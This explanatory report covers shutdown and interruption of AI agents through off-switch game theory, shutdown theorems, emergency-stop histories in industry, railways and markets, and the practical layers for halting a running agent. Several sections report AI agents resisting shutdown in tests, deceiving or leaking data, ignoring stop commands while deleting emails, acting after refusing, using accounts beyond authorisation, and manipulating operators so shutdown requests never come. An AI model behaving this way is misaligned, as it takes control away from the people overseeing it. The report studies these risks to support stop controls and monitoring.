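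- It can propose the action and let the human either allow it or switch the agent off.

A human who knows U will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. Deferring therefore yields the larger of U and 0, and its average value is E[max(U, 0)]. This can't be worse than acting, which yields U, or switching off, which yields 0.

Suppose the payment agent has a batch of payments that it thinks has a 0.6 chance of being genuine and a 0.4 chance of being fraudulent. Paying the batch is worth +10 if it is genuine and −10 if it is fraudulent, so the expected value of acting is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the agent instead defers to a manager who knows the truth, the manager will allow a genuine batch and stop a fraudulent one. A stopped batch is worth 0, so the expected value of deferring is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The agent therefore does better by leaving the switch alone, even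 though it thinks the payments are probably genuine.

The extra 4 comes from information, as it did when an overnight pause gave the manager time to investigate. Here the agent learns something about U from the manager's decision. If it were already certain that the payments were genuine, it would learn nothing from that decision, so deferring would bring no gain.

### When the human makes mistakes

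Real managers don't always know whether the payments are good or bad. Suppose the manager makes the wrong decision at rate e in either case. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e. Acting is still worth 2, so deferring is worth less than acting once e exceeds 0.4.

In this example, the agent defers only to a manager whose error rate is lower than the agent's own chance of being wrong. An agent that is 95 per cent sure of the payments would defer only to a manager who errs less than 5 per cent of the time. An overconfident agent is therefore dangerous, because it will also override people who know better.

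An agent should sometimes override the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and think it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. But making every agent extremely unsure of itself doesn't solve the problem, because such an agent can't tell which actions are worth proposing. The resulting loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

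The agent also needs an accurate model of the human's mistakes. The original game assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the agent's choice for any pattern of beliefs and human errors.

Ordinary training data can give an AI the wrong model of a person. Developers often ask people to choose the better of two AI answers, without letting them reply that they can't compare the two. Someone who can't compare them but has to choose may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that even a perfectly rational person who is forced to choose in this way will look error-prone to the AI. If the AI also treats its estimate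 of that person's preferences as certain, deferring to them is never its best choice. The researchers recommend letting people say that two options are incomparable, and building AI systems that track their own uncertainty.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The manager in the first calculation knew everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their main example, an AI helps someone delete files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the deletion code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

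| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. But the AI knows that old code can do little damage. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. So the policy that is best for the person sometimes has the AI act without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational.

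Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information, or allowing a limited exchange of messages, can make the AI defer less often, because it changes the best division of labour between them. If the AI can pass on everything it has observed, always deferring is again among the best policies. A payment agent that sends the manager the invoice, the email and the account history is therefore a safer design than one that sends a one-line request for approval.

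The result also depends on consultation carrying no penalty. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave with showing this for the original game. In the payment example, the agent would stop asking a perfect manager if each question carried a penalty of more than 4. All these versions of the game assume that the agent is trying to benefit the human, which a manager cannot easily check when the agent has just bypassed the off switch.

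### How interruptions change what an agent learns

Even an agent with a well-chosen goal can learn to avoid being paused if it is paused repeatedly. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) consider a warehouse robot trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and whenever it rains an operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside. These shutdowns reduce the average reward for going out to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. In the same way, a robot that could disable its stop button might learn to do so.

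Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not change what it eventually learns to do, so that it ends up behaving as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's behaviour, not as part of the world the agent is learning about.

Whether interruptions distort what an agent learns depends on its learning algorithm. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will make the best available move next, so a forced stop does not distort the estimate. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses the move that the agent actually makes next, even if an operator forced it, so the agent learns to avoid places where operators intervene. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by replacing the forced move in Sarsa's estimate with the one the agent would have chosen.

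Their proofs concern long-run behaviour, and the agent must escape some early interruptions so that it can explore. They were unsure whether the repair extends to policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each move. Developers commonly train language models with methods from this family.

An agent that ignores the possibility of interruption will also fail to prepare for one. It might start a batch of forty payments just before a planned pause. Orseau and Armstrong left open the problem of how to get an agent that will be off for an hour at 2 a.m. to put its work in order beforehand without trying to prevent the pause.

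### Why useful agents tend to care about the button

Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about agents whose choices meet certain consistency conditions. Such an agent "prefers" something only in the sense that it acts as if it does.

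According to the first theorem, an agent with a preference about whether the button is pressed will try to bring about the outcome it prefers. The proof assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, favours better odds of that outcome, and has no preference about tampering in itself.

A designer might therefore want an agent with no preference about the button. The second theorem shows why this is difficult. Suppose an agent prefers finding more facts to fewer, and can find from zero to five facts in either a short run, which ends in early shutdown, or a long run. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and four in a long one, it must prefer four in a short run to four in a long one. Of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one, it can lack a preference in at most six. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to want the button pressed or left alone.

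The third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to prevent a shutdown, even though patience is part of what makes an agent useful. For example, an agent that would rather find 101 facts later than 50 now will also give up finding 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101 later.

Thornley doubts that training an agent to dislike tampering with the button can give much assurance, because the agent may learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering it encountered in training, or its dislike may be too weak when tampering would offer a large enough gain. He is exploring agents with incomplete preferences, which would have no preference between a short run and a long one even if one became slightly better.

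*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the theorems do not show that shutdownable agents are hard to build. An agent may generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when someone asks, because that person may have foreseen a catastrophe. An agent that cares about human wishes would also not be indifferent to defying a direct order. On this view, Thornley's pessimistic conclusion requires also assuming that the agent badly misunderstands human preferences or cares little about them. The theorems can't settle the remaining disagreement, which is about what kind of agent training produces.

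### Ranking the stop command above everything else

Another approach is to reward the agent for obeying. Suppose obeying a stop command is worth 100 and each completed task is worth 10. The agent will give up nine tasks to obey, but it will disobey if it can complete eleven. Enough tasks will outweigh any finite bonus. With an infinite bonus, the agent could no longer tell a good task from a better one, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 5.

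Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose a lexical ranking, which works like alphabetical order. The agent first compares its options by whether they comply with the human's instruction about shutdown, and it considers the tasks only to break ties. No number of tasks can outweigh a stop command, and the agent can still choose sensibly among tasks while it is running. The ranking has to cover instructions to stay on as well as instructions to shut down, because an agent that simply valued being off would shut itself down.

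Strict rankings usually cause trouble when a rule is vague or its consequences are uncertain. A self-driving car that ranked "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive, because every journey risks a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues consider a stop command easier to rank first because it is clear and people can prepare for its consequences. An airline can switch off an autopilot because a qualified pilot is there to take over. The argument depends on someone having arranged a safe state. Without one, an agent that controls a hospital's oxygen supply would still obey a stop command, even if the command was mistaken or forged.

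How to build this ranking into a real system remains an open question. Benavoli and colleagues warn that an agent could fail to learn it from examples of human choices, particularly if the examples don't record whether the human wanted the agent to stop. Their model also leaves out time, so it doesn't cover an agent that acts now to gain influence over the button later.

### What changes when the halt is temporary

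A simple calculation shows how much less an agent loses from a pause than from termination. The numbers are invented, and the calculation is not a result from any of these papers. Suppose an agent produces the same value every hour and discounts future value by a factor of 0.99 for each hour of delay. The agent is certain that a pause will last 24 hours, that the operator will then restore it fully, and that its work will still be there.

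The pause pushes all its future value back by 24 hours, which leaves 0.99²⁴, or about 79 per cent. **The agent loses about 21 per cent of its future value from the pause and 100 per cent from termination.**

The difference affects whether resistance is worth the risk. Suppose the operator terminates any agent caught resisting. An agent already facing termination has nothing more to lose, so it gains by resisting if it has any chance of success. An agent facing the 24-hour pause gains only if its chance of being caught is below 21 per cent.

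Thornley's link between patience and resistance is also weaker when the shutdown is temporary. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 increases what the agent loses from termination from 100 to 1,000 hours of present work, but increases what it loses from the pause only from about 21 hours to just under 24. However patient the agent is, it would never give up more than a day's work to avoid a day's pause.

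In the off-switch game, an agent can tolerate more human error when a halt is only a pause. For the payment agent that defers to a manager with error rate e, if a mistaken halt only delays a good batch by a day, at the same 21 per cent loss, deferring is worth about 6 − 5.3e instead of 6 − 10e. The agent should then defer unless the manager is wrong more than about three times in four.

These advantages depend on the agent expecting to resume. If it thinks the pause has a one-in-two chance of becoming permanent, its expected loss rises from 21 to about 61 per cent. A deadline can also raise the loss. If the agent's only task is to pay a deposit by midnight, a pause until morning makes it fail completely. Reliable resumption conditions weaken the motive to resist, but even on the most favourable assumptions the loss is above zero, so an agent that could avoid the pause without any loss or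 risk would still have a reason to do so.

### What tests have found

Benavoli and colleagues note that some leading language models have resisted shutdown in tests. Resisting shutdown does not appear to be the most common way for agents to misbehave. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) placed 21 AI agents in realistic workplace scenarios that contained no malicious instructions and always offered a harmless option. Each scenario gave the agent one of five motives for misconduct. On average, the agents took a risky action, such as deceiving someone or leaking data, in 20.9 per cent of scenarios. The rate was 26.0 per cent when the motive was to take a shortcut and 15.8 per cent when it was to resist shutdown or restrictions.

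The 15.8 per cent figure includes risky actions of any target type in those scenarios, so it is not the share of agents that refused to shut down. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rate is lower because developers have focused on shutdown in safety training. They tested models available by January 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

Asking an agent how it would behave is a poor substitute for such tests. When Chen and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 only to judge whether the risky actions were ethical, it approved of them in about 3 per cent of cases, but it took them in 20 per cent of cases when it had to act.

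Tests of obedience can miss manipulation that prevents a shutdown request. *ShutdownMod* (2026) adds a shutdown request to existing agent tests and measures whether the agent complies once the request arrives. An agent that had manipulated its operator into never making the request would receive a perfect score. Perez concludes that engineers have made real progress on shutdown resistance but have not reached a robust solution, which is a reason for operators to have stop controls outside the model as well.

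## The record of emergency stops in machines, railways and stock markets

Engineers have put stop controls on machines since the nineteenth century, and accident investigators have recorded what happened when people used them, misused them or failed to use them. Most of this evidence comes from investigations of single accidents, which can establish why a stop failed but not how often such stops fail. Stock exchanges offer something closer to an experiment, because they halt trading automatically at thresholds known in advance.

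### A button that anyone may press

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The steps caught his clothing, which tightened around his throat. Beside the escalator was a marked stop button that anyone could press without permission or training. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reported that about twelve people walked past before someone called the emergency services, roughly eighteen minutes after the fall. According to Perez, two people pulled at him briefly and moved on. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5.21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

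On 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reported that this time the rider ahead of her pressed the button, and the woman escaped with a hand injury. Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. The escalator and its button were the same in both accidents, but in May the press had shown surveillance video of the first one, and the transit authority had begun a campaign reminding riders to use the button. In June, passers-by in neighbouring Cambridge stopped an escalator that had trapped another person, who was unhurt, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026).

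The publicity may well have helped, but two rescues are too few to prove it. The people who passed McCluskey were also on a parallel staircase, whereas the July rescuer was on the escalator with the victim.

Publicising a stop button also makes misuse more likely. Washington's transit authority once avoided drawing attention to its escalator stop buttons because officials feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. Engineers can ease this problem by making the stop gentler. Washington's escalators had a "glide stop" for ordinary halts, which brought the steps to rest over up to 60 inches, but their emergency stop was abrupt. In terms of Posner's inequality, a gentler stop reduces the harm from a false alarm, so an operator can safely let more people use the button.

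Another option is to make a particular person responsible for stopping the machine. When a passenger with a cart fell on a Washington escalator, the station manager shut it down about 57 seconds later, according to the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026).

### Shutting down a chemical plant

Stopping an escalator is usually harmless, but cutting the power to a chemical reactor can make it more dangerous than it was while running. If the reaction gives off heat and a pump circulates water to cool it, cutting all the power stops the pump but not the reaction. The rising temperature speeds up the reaction, and the pressure may grow until the vessel bursts or releases toxic gas. To shut the reactor down safely, operators have to close the valve that admits fresh material, keep the cooling on until the reaction has died down, release the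 pressure, and then switch off the pump, in that order.

Many plants can carry out such a sequence automatically. Perez describes several layers of protection, beginning with an operator who responds to an alarm. If that fails and a measurement such as temperature or pressure crosses a set threshold, a safety instrumented system takes over. Its sensors detect the problem, its logic selects the response, and its valves bring the plant to a safe state. If the shutdown does not work, relief valves and physical containment provide further protection. Engineers often design the system's valves to move to their safe positions when they lose power or a signal. A power failure then starts a planned shutdown in which the feed valve closes and the cooling valve opens.

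The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 similarly distinguishes between kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, while a category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control before cutting the power. Cutting the power immediately may be the best way to stop a saw, but a robot arm may need power to put down what it is carrying. Killing the payment agent's process halfway through a batch is equivalent to a category 0 stop.

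Because a badly executed shutdown can cause an accident, US rules assign emergency shutdowns of chemical plants to qualified operators. But another worker may be the first to notice the danger. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

A shutdown also depends on someone or something recognising the danger. At DuPont's La Porte plant in 2014, alarms warned of high pressure, but the operators attributed it to a familiar problem with condensed water. Toxic methyl mercaptan then escaped and killed four workers. Attackers can also target the shutdown system itself. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram its safety controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.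 Had it gone unnoticed, it might have disabled the plant's protection in an emergency.

### Why a passenger alarm may not stop the train

Emergencies are hard to deal with on a train in a tunnel because rescuers can't easily reach it, passengers who climb out may touch a live rail, and other trains are using the same line. An 1868 British law therefore required railways to give passengers a way to communicate with the crew, without giving them control of the brakes. On many modern trains, a passenger who sets off the alarm between stations alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform.

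According to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014), the passenger alarm on London Underground trains applies the emergency brake if any part of the train is at a platform. Otherwise the train continues automatically to the next station, where staff can deal with the emergency more easily.

The rule did not work smoothly at Holland Park on 25 August 2013. Staff at the previous station had reported a burning smell, and controllers had 73 seconds to radio the driver to keep the train at Holland Park, but they did not. As the train pulled out, smoke from a faulty motor entered the carriages and a passenger pulled the alarm. The train had moved only about five metres, so it braked, with the front of the first carriage in the tunnel and the rest still at the platform.

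The driver asked over the intercom what was wrong. Passengers shouted that there was a fire, but he thought they were shouting about a fight. The doors stayed locked because Underground rules required him to investigate first and make sure no door would open into the tunnel. He left his cab without his radio, so the controllers, who could see the platform on camera, could not reach him. Passengers in other carriages heard no announcement and pulled six more alarms. After about 100 seconds, people began climbing over the barriers between the carriages to reach the platform. Around thirteen got out this way, including at least two children, before the driver opened the doors just under four minutes after the stop.

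Nobody reported an injury, and the investigators concluded that the passengers had been at virtually no risk from fire. Climbing between the carriages was more dangerous because they could have fallen onto the track. The brake had worked, but the people on board did not know whether anyone was dealing with the smoke. Three months later, passengers at South Kensington reportedly stayed calm in heavier smoke, so smoke alone does not explain the panic.

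The investigators made six recommendations, including a review of the alarm's design and better training for drivers who face several alarms at once. In 2015 the rail regulator reported all six as "implemented" (Eyles, 2015). For the alarm, this meant that London Underground had reviewed the design and proposed no further action (Rail Accident Investigation Branch, *Recommendation(s) Status*).

*Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (Rail Accident Investigation Branch, 2024) describes a similar incident ten years after Holland Park. Smoke entered a train, which then stopped partly in a tunnel. The doors stayed closed, and around 100 of an estimated 500 passengers climbed out. In comments published by Railway Gazette, the chief inspector of rail accidents said London Underground had used Holland Park in staff training for several years but then dropped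 it.

Railways also have to deal with false alarms. One British operator, Greater Anglia, counted 219 malicious alarm activations in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about nineteen minutes each. A system that sends the alarm to the driver first can limit these delays, but only if the driver can understand the message and answer it.

Older railway rules covered failures of communication. Train crews warned following trains by placing small explosive charges on the rails. According to the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, a driver who set one off had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. OpenAI's thirty-minute rule for its AI monitor handles doubt the same way.

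### Lac-Mégantic: a stopped train without a safe state

On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil at Nantes, Quebec, on a track that sloped down towards the town of Lac-Mégantic, just over seven miles away. The train had hand brakes, which hold a wagon mechanically until somebody releases them, and air brakes on the locomotives, which need compressed air from a running engine.

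The engineer set seven hand brakes. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada later calculated that the train needed at least seventeen. He tested them with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so he couldn't tell that the hand brakes were too weak. The train stayed where it was, and he left for the night with one engine running.

That engine then caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off the electrical breakers in the cab, as railway instructions directed. The railway had sent an employee to meet them, but he had no background in operating locomotives. Everyone left after the fire was out. No engine was now supplying air to the brakes, and the pressure slowly leaked away.

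The train began to roll just before one in the morning. It derailed in the centre of Lac-Mégantic at about 1.15, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

It was reasonable for the firefighters to shut down the engine, since it was burning. But the running engine was also helping to hold the train, and nobody at the scene realized this. The train appeared safe only because the engine was still running. A better test would have been to release the air brakes and see whether the hand brakes could hold the train by themselves.

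After the disaster, according to Perez, the Canadian government ordered railways to keep unauthorised people out of unattended locomotives and to remove the reverser, the handle that sets the direction of travel. It also banned them from leaving a locomotive unattended on a main track while it was coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods. Regulators of other machines also plan for how to stop them safely. When the US aviation authority grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, it let aircraft already in the air land first.

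### Pilots who do not break off a landing

Pilots can abort a landing without asking anyone. If an aircraft is too fast, too high or badly lined up at a set height on its way to the runway, the approach is unstable and the rules require a go-around, in which the pilot climbs away and tries again. But pilots go around in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches, according to Perez, who cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project.

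In most of the other 97 per cent, the aircraft lands safely, so these are not missed suspensions. Pilots continue partly because each safe landing gives them more reason to trust their own judgement over the rule, even if every such landing is riskier than it should be. A go-around usually takes some fuel and a few minutes, so it can be worthwhile even when an accident is very unlikely. But it also carries some risk, and the 3 per cent figure does not show how many continued landings were bad decisions. The industry has responded with automatic warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

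A finance manager could fall into the same habit. If the first ten alarms about the payment agent prove harmless, the manager may ignore the eleventh, even though the firm's rules require a pause.

### Automatic halts in stock markets

Stock exchanges automate this decision. US exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts, called circuit breakers, after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell almost 23 per cent in a day. The halts give buyers time to come forward and let brokers collect money that clients owe on losing positions. Since 2013, the US thresholds have been based on the S&P 500 index of large companies. China briefly had a similar system, based on its CSI 300 index, that halted trading after rises as well as falls of the same size.

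| Market | Fall since the previous close | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 7% | 15 minutes, if before 3.25 p.m. |
| United States | 13% | 15 minutes, if before 3.25 p.m. |
| United States | 20% | Rest of the day |
| China, January 2016 | 5% | 15 minutes |
| China, January 2016 | 7% | Rest of the day |

The US system halted trading for fifteen minutes on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, each time after the S&P 500 fell 7 per cent as investors reacted to the COVID-19 pandemic. The index never reached the 13 per cent threshold. It closed down 7.6, 9.5, 12.0 and 5.2 per cent, so it fell further after the first three halts and partly recovered after the fourth. A halt is meant to let people trade in a more orderly way, whatever the right price turns out to be, so a lower close does not mean that the halt failed.

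China's stock market circuit breaker took effect on 1 January 2016. On 4 January, the first trading day, the CSI 300 fell 5 per cent and trading stopped. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7 per cent within about seven minutes and the market closed for the day. On 7 January, the market closed after less than fifteen minutes of actual trading. The regulator withdrew the circuit breaker that evening, and its spokesman said that it had drawn prices towards the threshold.

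Investors had other reasons to sell that week. China's currency was falling, manufacturing data were weak, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. On 11 January, with no circuit breaker in force, the CSI 300 fell again, by about 5 per cent. The circuit breaker can't have been the only cause of the falls, but it may have made them faster. After the first halt, prices had to fall only two more percentage points before investors lost the chance to sell until the next day. In the United States, prices have to fall another six points, and the second halt lasts only fifteen minutes.

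### The magnet effect

Economists call it the "magnet effect" when traders rush to trade before a halt and so make the halt more likely. Suppose an investor needs to sell shares by the end of the day. Waiting an hour would probably bring a price 0.5 per cent better, but if trading halts first, the investor will have to borrow money at a cost of 3 per cent. The investor should sell immediately if the chance of a halt is above 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 3), or about one in seven. If many investors reason this way, their sales push the price towards the threshold for a halt, which makes a halt more likely and persuades others to sell.

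*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows that a similar effect can arise even if every investor is rational. Its model has one stock, which pays out at the end of the day, and two groups of investors who disagree about its prospects. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy extra shares. While the market is open, they can limit their risk by selling shares as the price falls. Once a halt closes the market until the payout, they can no longer sell, and a very bad payout would leave them unable to repay their debts.

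The optimists therefore have to sell all the shares they bought with borrowed money before the market closes. Only the pessimists can buy them, and they will pay no more than their own lower valuation. **The pessimists' valuation therefore sets the price at the moment of the halt, even if they own only a small part of the market's wealth.**

Suppose the stock closed yesterday at 100, and a fall to 93 will halt trading. After some bad news, the optimists value it at 103 and the pessimists at 93, and both groups are equally wealthy. Without a circuit breaker, the price would fall by about 2 per cent, to 98. With one, the optimists have to give up the shares they bought with borrowed money, and the price falls to 93, which halts trading. In the full model, investors foresee this and sell earlier, so the price falls more steeply as it approaches the threshold.

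In the basic model, the market stays closed until the stock pays out. A halt of only fifteen minutes gives a borrower much less reason to sell everything beforehand, because prices will probably not move far enough in that time to cause bankruptcy. The model is therefore more reason to worry about closures like China's than about the short halts in New York.

The magnet effect is hard to measure because prices approaching a threshold are usually falling for some other reason. Researchers have to show that prices fall faster near the threshold than they otherwise would have. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, studied the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which limited how far each stock could move in a day. They found that prices accelerated strongly towards the upper limit, but they found only weak evidence of this near the lower one, so fear of being unable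 to sell cannot be the whole explanation.

Other markets have shown no such effect. Berkman and Steenbeek (1998) compared futures on Japan's Nikkei index, which traders could buy and sell in Osaka under strict price limits or in Singapore under looser ones. The study found no pull towards the Osaka limit as prices neared it, but trading moved to Singapore. Abad and Pascual (2007), in *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, studied the Spanish exchange, where a stock that reaches its limit enters a short auction. They found that prices near the limit tended to turn back. Investors could still trade in Singapore in the first case and within minutes in the second, which may have removed the reason to rush. But the markets differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish this.

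A working group of US exchanges and financial firms reviewed the four trading halts of March 2020 and found no significant magnet effect. Its members had an interest in defending their own system. Three of the halts also came within minutes of the opening, after heavy selling overnight, so investors had almost no time to rush to sell before trading stopped. Only the halt on 18 March, in the early afternoon, could have been a proper test of the effect.

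### What carries over to AI systems and people

The trigger is the hardest part of these systems to copy. A plant engineer can measure a reactor's temperature and calculate when it will become dangerous, and an exchange can calculate an index exactly, but a finance manager cannot measure fraud. A firm could pause its payment agent after three payments to new accounts in an hour, though that number is only a rough guide to theft.

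Even a precise threshold can go out of date. In October 1997, US circuit breakers closed the market early after a fall of about 7 per cent. The exchanges had set the thresholds in index points, which represented smaller percentage falls as share prices rose. The exchanges switched to percentages the following year. A growing business would have to adjust its payment limits for the same reason.

Another difference from a reactor is that traders change their behaviour when they expect a shutdown, and an AI agent or a person might too. An agent that has to pay forty suppliers by five o'clock might send all the remaining payments at once if it predicts that it is about to be paused. Keeping the threshold secret would make this harder, but it would be unfair to a person or company that needs to know the rule to obey it. Short pauses with reliable resumption are a better remedy where they are possible,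 because the halted party gains less by rushing.

The fixed length of a trading halt suits a danger that may ease with time. After fifteen minutes, buyers may have arrived and frightened investors may have calmed down, so trading can resume even if nobody has found out what caused the fall. A chemical plant can't restart just because time has passed if the fault that shut it down is still there. The same is true of the payment agent, which would resume after fifteen minutes with the same forged invoice in its inbox.

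## How a running AI agent is halted, held and restarted

Once the finance manager decides to pause the payment agent, someone has to choose what to switch off, because the agent is several pieces of software that different companies run. The model, which an AI company trained, takes in text and returns text, and cannot pay anyone by itself. The manufacturer runs a separate program that sends the model the invoices, reads its replies and carries out the requests in them. The program does this with credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give access to the firm's bank and email accounts. Perez stresses this division because the program is conventional software, so people can stop it by conventional means whatever text the model produces.

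### Six places to stop an agent

| Place | Who controls it | What a halt there achieves | What keeps going |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The manufacturer, through its program | The program ignores the model's requests | Actions that the program has already started |
| Access to tools | The manufacturer, its bank and its email provider | The agent can no longer pay or send | The agent itself, with any tools it still has |
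| The server running the program | The manufacturer or its cloud provider | The agent takes no further steps | Queued payments, and tasks scheduled on other systems |
| The servers running the model | The AI company or its cloud provider | The program gets no more replies from that model | The program, which may switch to another model |
| The processors | The data centre's operator | Everything on those chips stops | The program, and copies of the model on other chips |
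| The power supply | The electricity company and the data centre's operator | The whole site goes dark | Backup generators, and other sites |

Telling the agent to stop is less reliable than any of these. Fortune (2026) reported that an AI agent used by Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, kept deleting her emails in bulk after she repeatedly told it to stop, and she had to cut it off another way. The model processes a typed command as more text, and its next output is not guaranteed to comply.

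An agent can keep working on a task after refusing it. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes tests in which agents declined a malicious request in writing, then inspected files or made changes. The program running the agents had treated the refusal as ordinary text and prompted the model for its next step. A safer program would end the run when the model refuses. It would also check for a stop signal, stored where the model cannot alter it, before carrying out any request.

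Removing an agent's tools works regardless of what the model produces. Salesforce's product, for example, blocks the credentials an agent needs. Perez distinguishes hard stops, which revoke an agent's identity and authorisations, from soft stops, which only reduce its permissions. With a soft stop, the manager could remove the agent's permission to make payments but let it keep reading invoices. But a firm can only revoke credentials it knows about. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University study by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), notes that agents have acquired and used accounts their operators didn't know about.

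A technician at the program's server can either freeze the program, which preserves its working record, or kill it. Neither step reverses a payment the bank has already accepted or stops an attacker who has copied the credentials and is using them from another computer.

The AI company can refuse requests from one customer or withdraw the model from everyone, but it can't always be as selective as it would like. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models in June 2026, Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it had to cut off all of them.

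Switching off the processors is an even worse way to stop a single payment agent. A server that runs a popular model usually answers many customers at once, so switching off its processors could interrupt other firms. The agent could still carry on, because the AI company's software will probably send the agent's requests to another server.

### The narrowest halt that works

Feldgoise and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sort these options by intervention level, from the hardware up to the software and networks through which an AI system acts. The owner of each level has the technical means to carry out a halt and may not be the company that built the AI. Actions at each level can be narrow or broad. At the network level, the owner can block one address or cut the connections between many addresses, and at the infrastructure level,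 disconnect one chip or a whole data centre.

The right way to halt an agent depends on the incident. For a criminal using a commercial AI model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest measures such as blocking the user's network address or restricting access to the model. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader halts at once, and more coordination among the parties who carry them out. A narrow halt is safe only if the halting party knows where the agent is running and how it is causing harm. Otherwise, that party may have to start with a broad halt and narrow it as more becomes known.

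The manager knows where the payment agent is but not what is wrong with it. The fourth payment is the most urgent, so the manager first asks the bank to hold it. Next, the manager removes the agent's permission to pay. But an attacker steering the agent could still use it to email suppliers or alter their records, so the manager also asks a technician to freeze the program. All three steps affect only the manufacturer's own agent, and nobody needs to contact the AI company.

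Someone should then check that the halt has worked, a step that CSET's list of questions for policymakers also covers. A colleague could try to pay one cent with the agent's credentials, which should fail, and ask the bank whether it has received any new instructions.

### Detecting gradual drift

Three large payments to an unknown account gave the manager an obvious reason to act. But harm can also build up gradually from permitted steps, as when an agent reads a confidential file, summarises it and emails the summary to someone outside the firm. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) calls this safety drift and tries to predict it early enough for someone to intervene.

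The monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules convert this record into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. An agent that reaches "violated" stays at that level because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

Dhodapkar and Pishori ran 40 simulated workplace tasks several times each with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model, 357 runs in total, to estimate how agents move between these levels. They treated this movement as a Markov chain, in which the chance of moving to another level depends only on the current one. Across all tasks, an agent at the mild level had a 13 per cent chance of a violation at the next step, a 74 per cent chance of staying at mild and a 13 per cent chance of rising to elevated. An agent at the elevated level had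 a 7 per cent chance of a violation at the next step. For an agent at the mild level, the chance of a violation within two steps is therefore 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07, or about 24 per cent.

In research and communication tasks, an agent at the mild level had an 85 per cent chance of a violation within five steps, while in system administration and debugging the chance stayed below 5 per cent at every level. Because the danger varies so much, the monitor uses separate probabilities for each type of task. Before every action, it looks up the chance of a violation in the next few steps and intervenes if that chance exceeds a set threshold. It can block the action, warn the agent, suggest a safer alternative or pause for human approval.

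Dhodapkar and Pishori set aside 72 runs for testing. The monitor flagged 36 of the 38 runs that ended in a violation, on average 3.7 steps before the violation. It also flagged 4 of the 34 safe runs. An AI model that judged each step separately caught only 20 of the violations and raised 13 false alarms.

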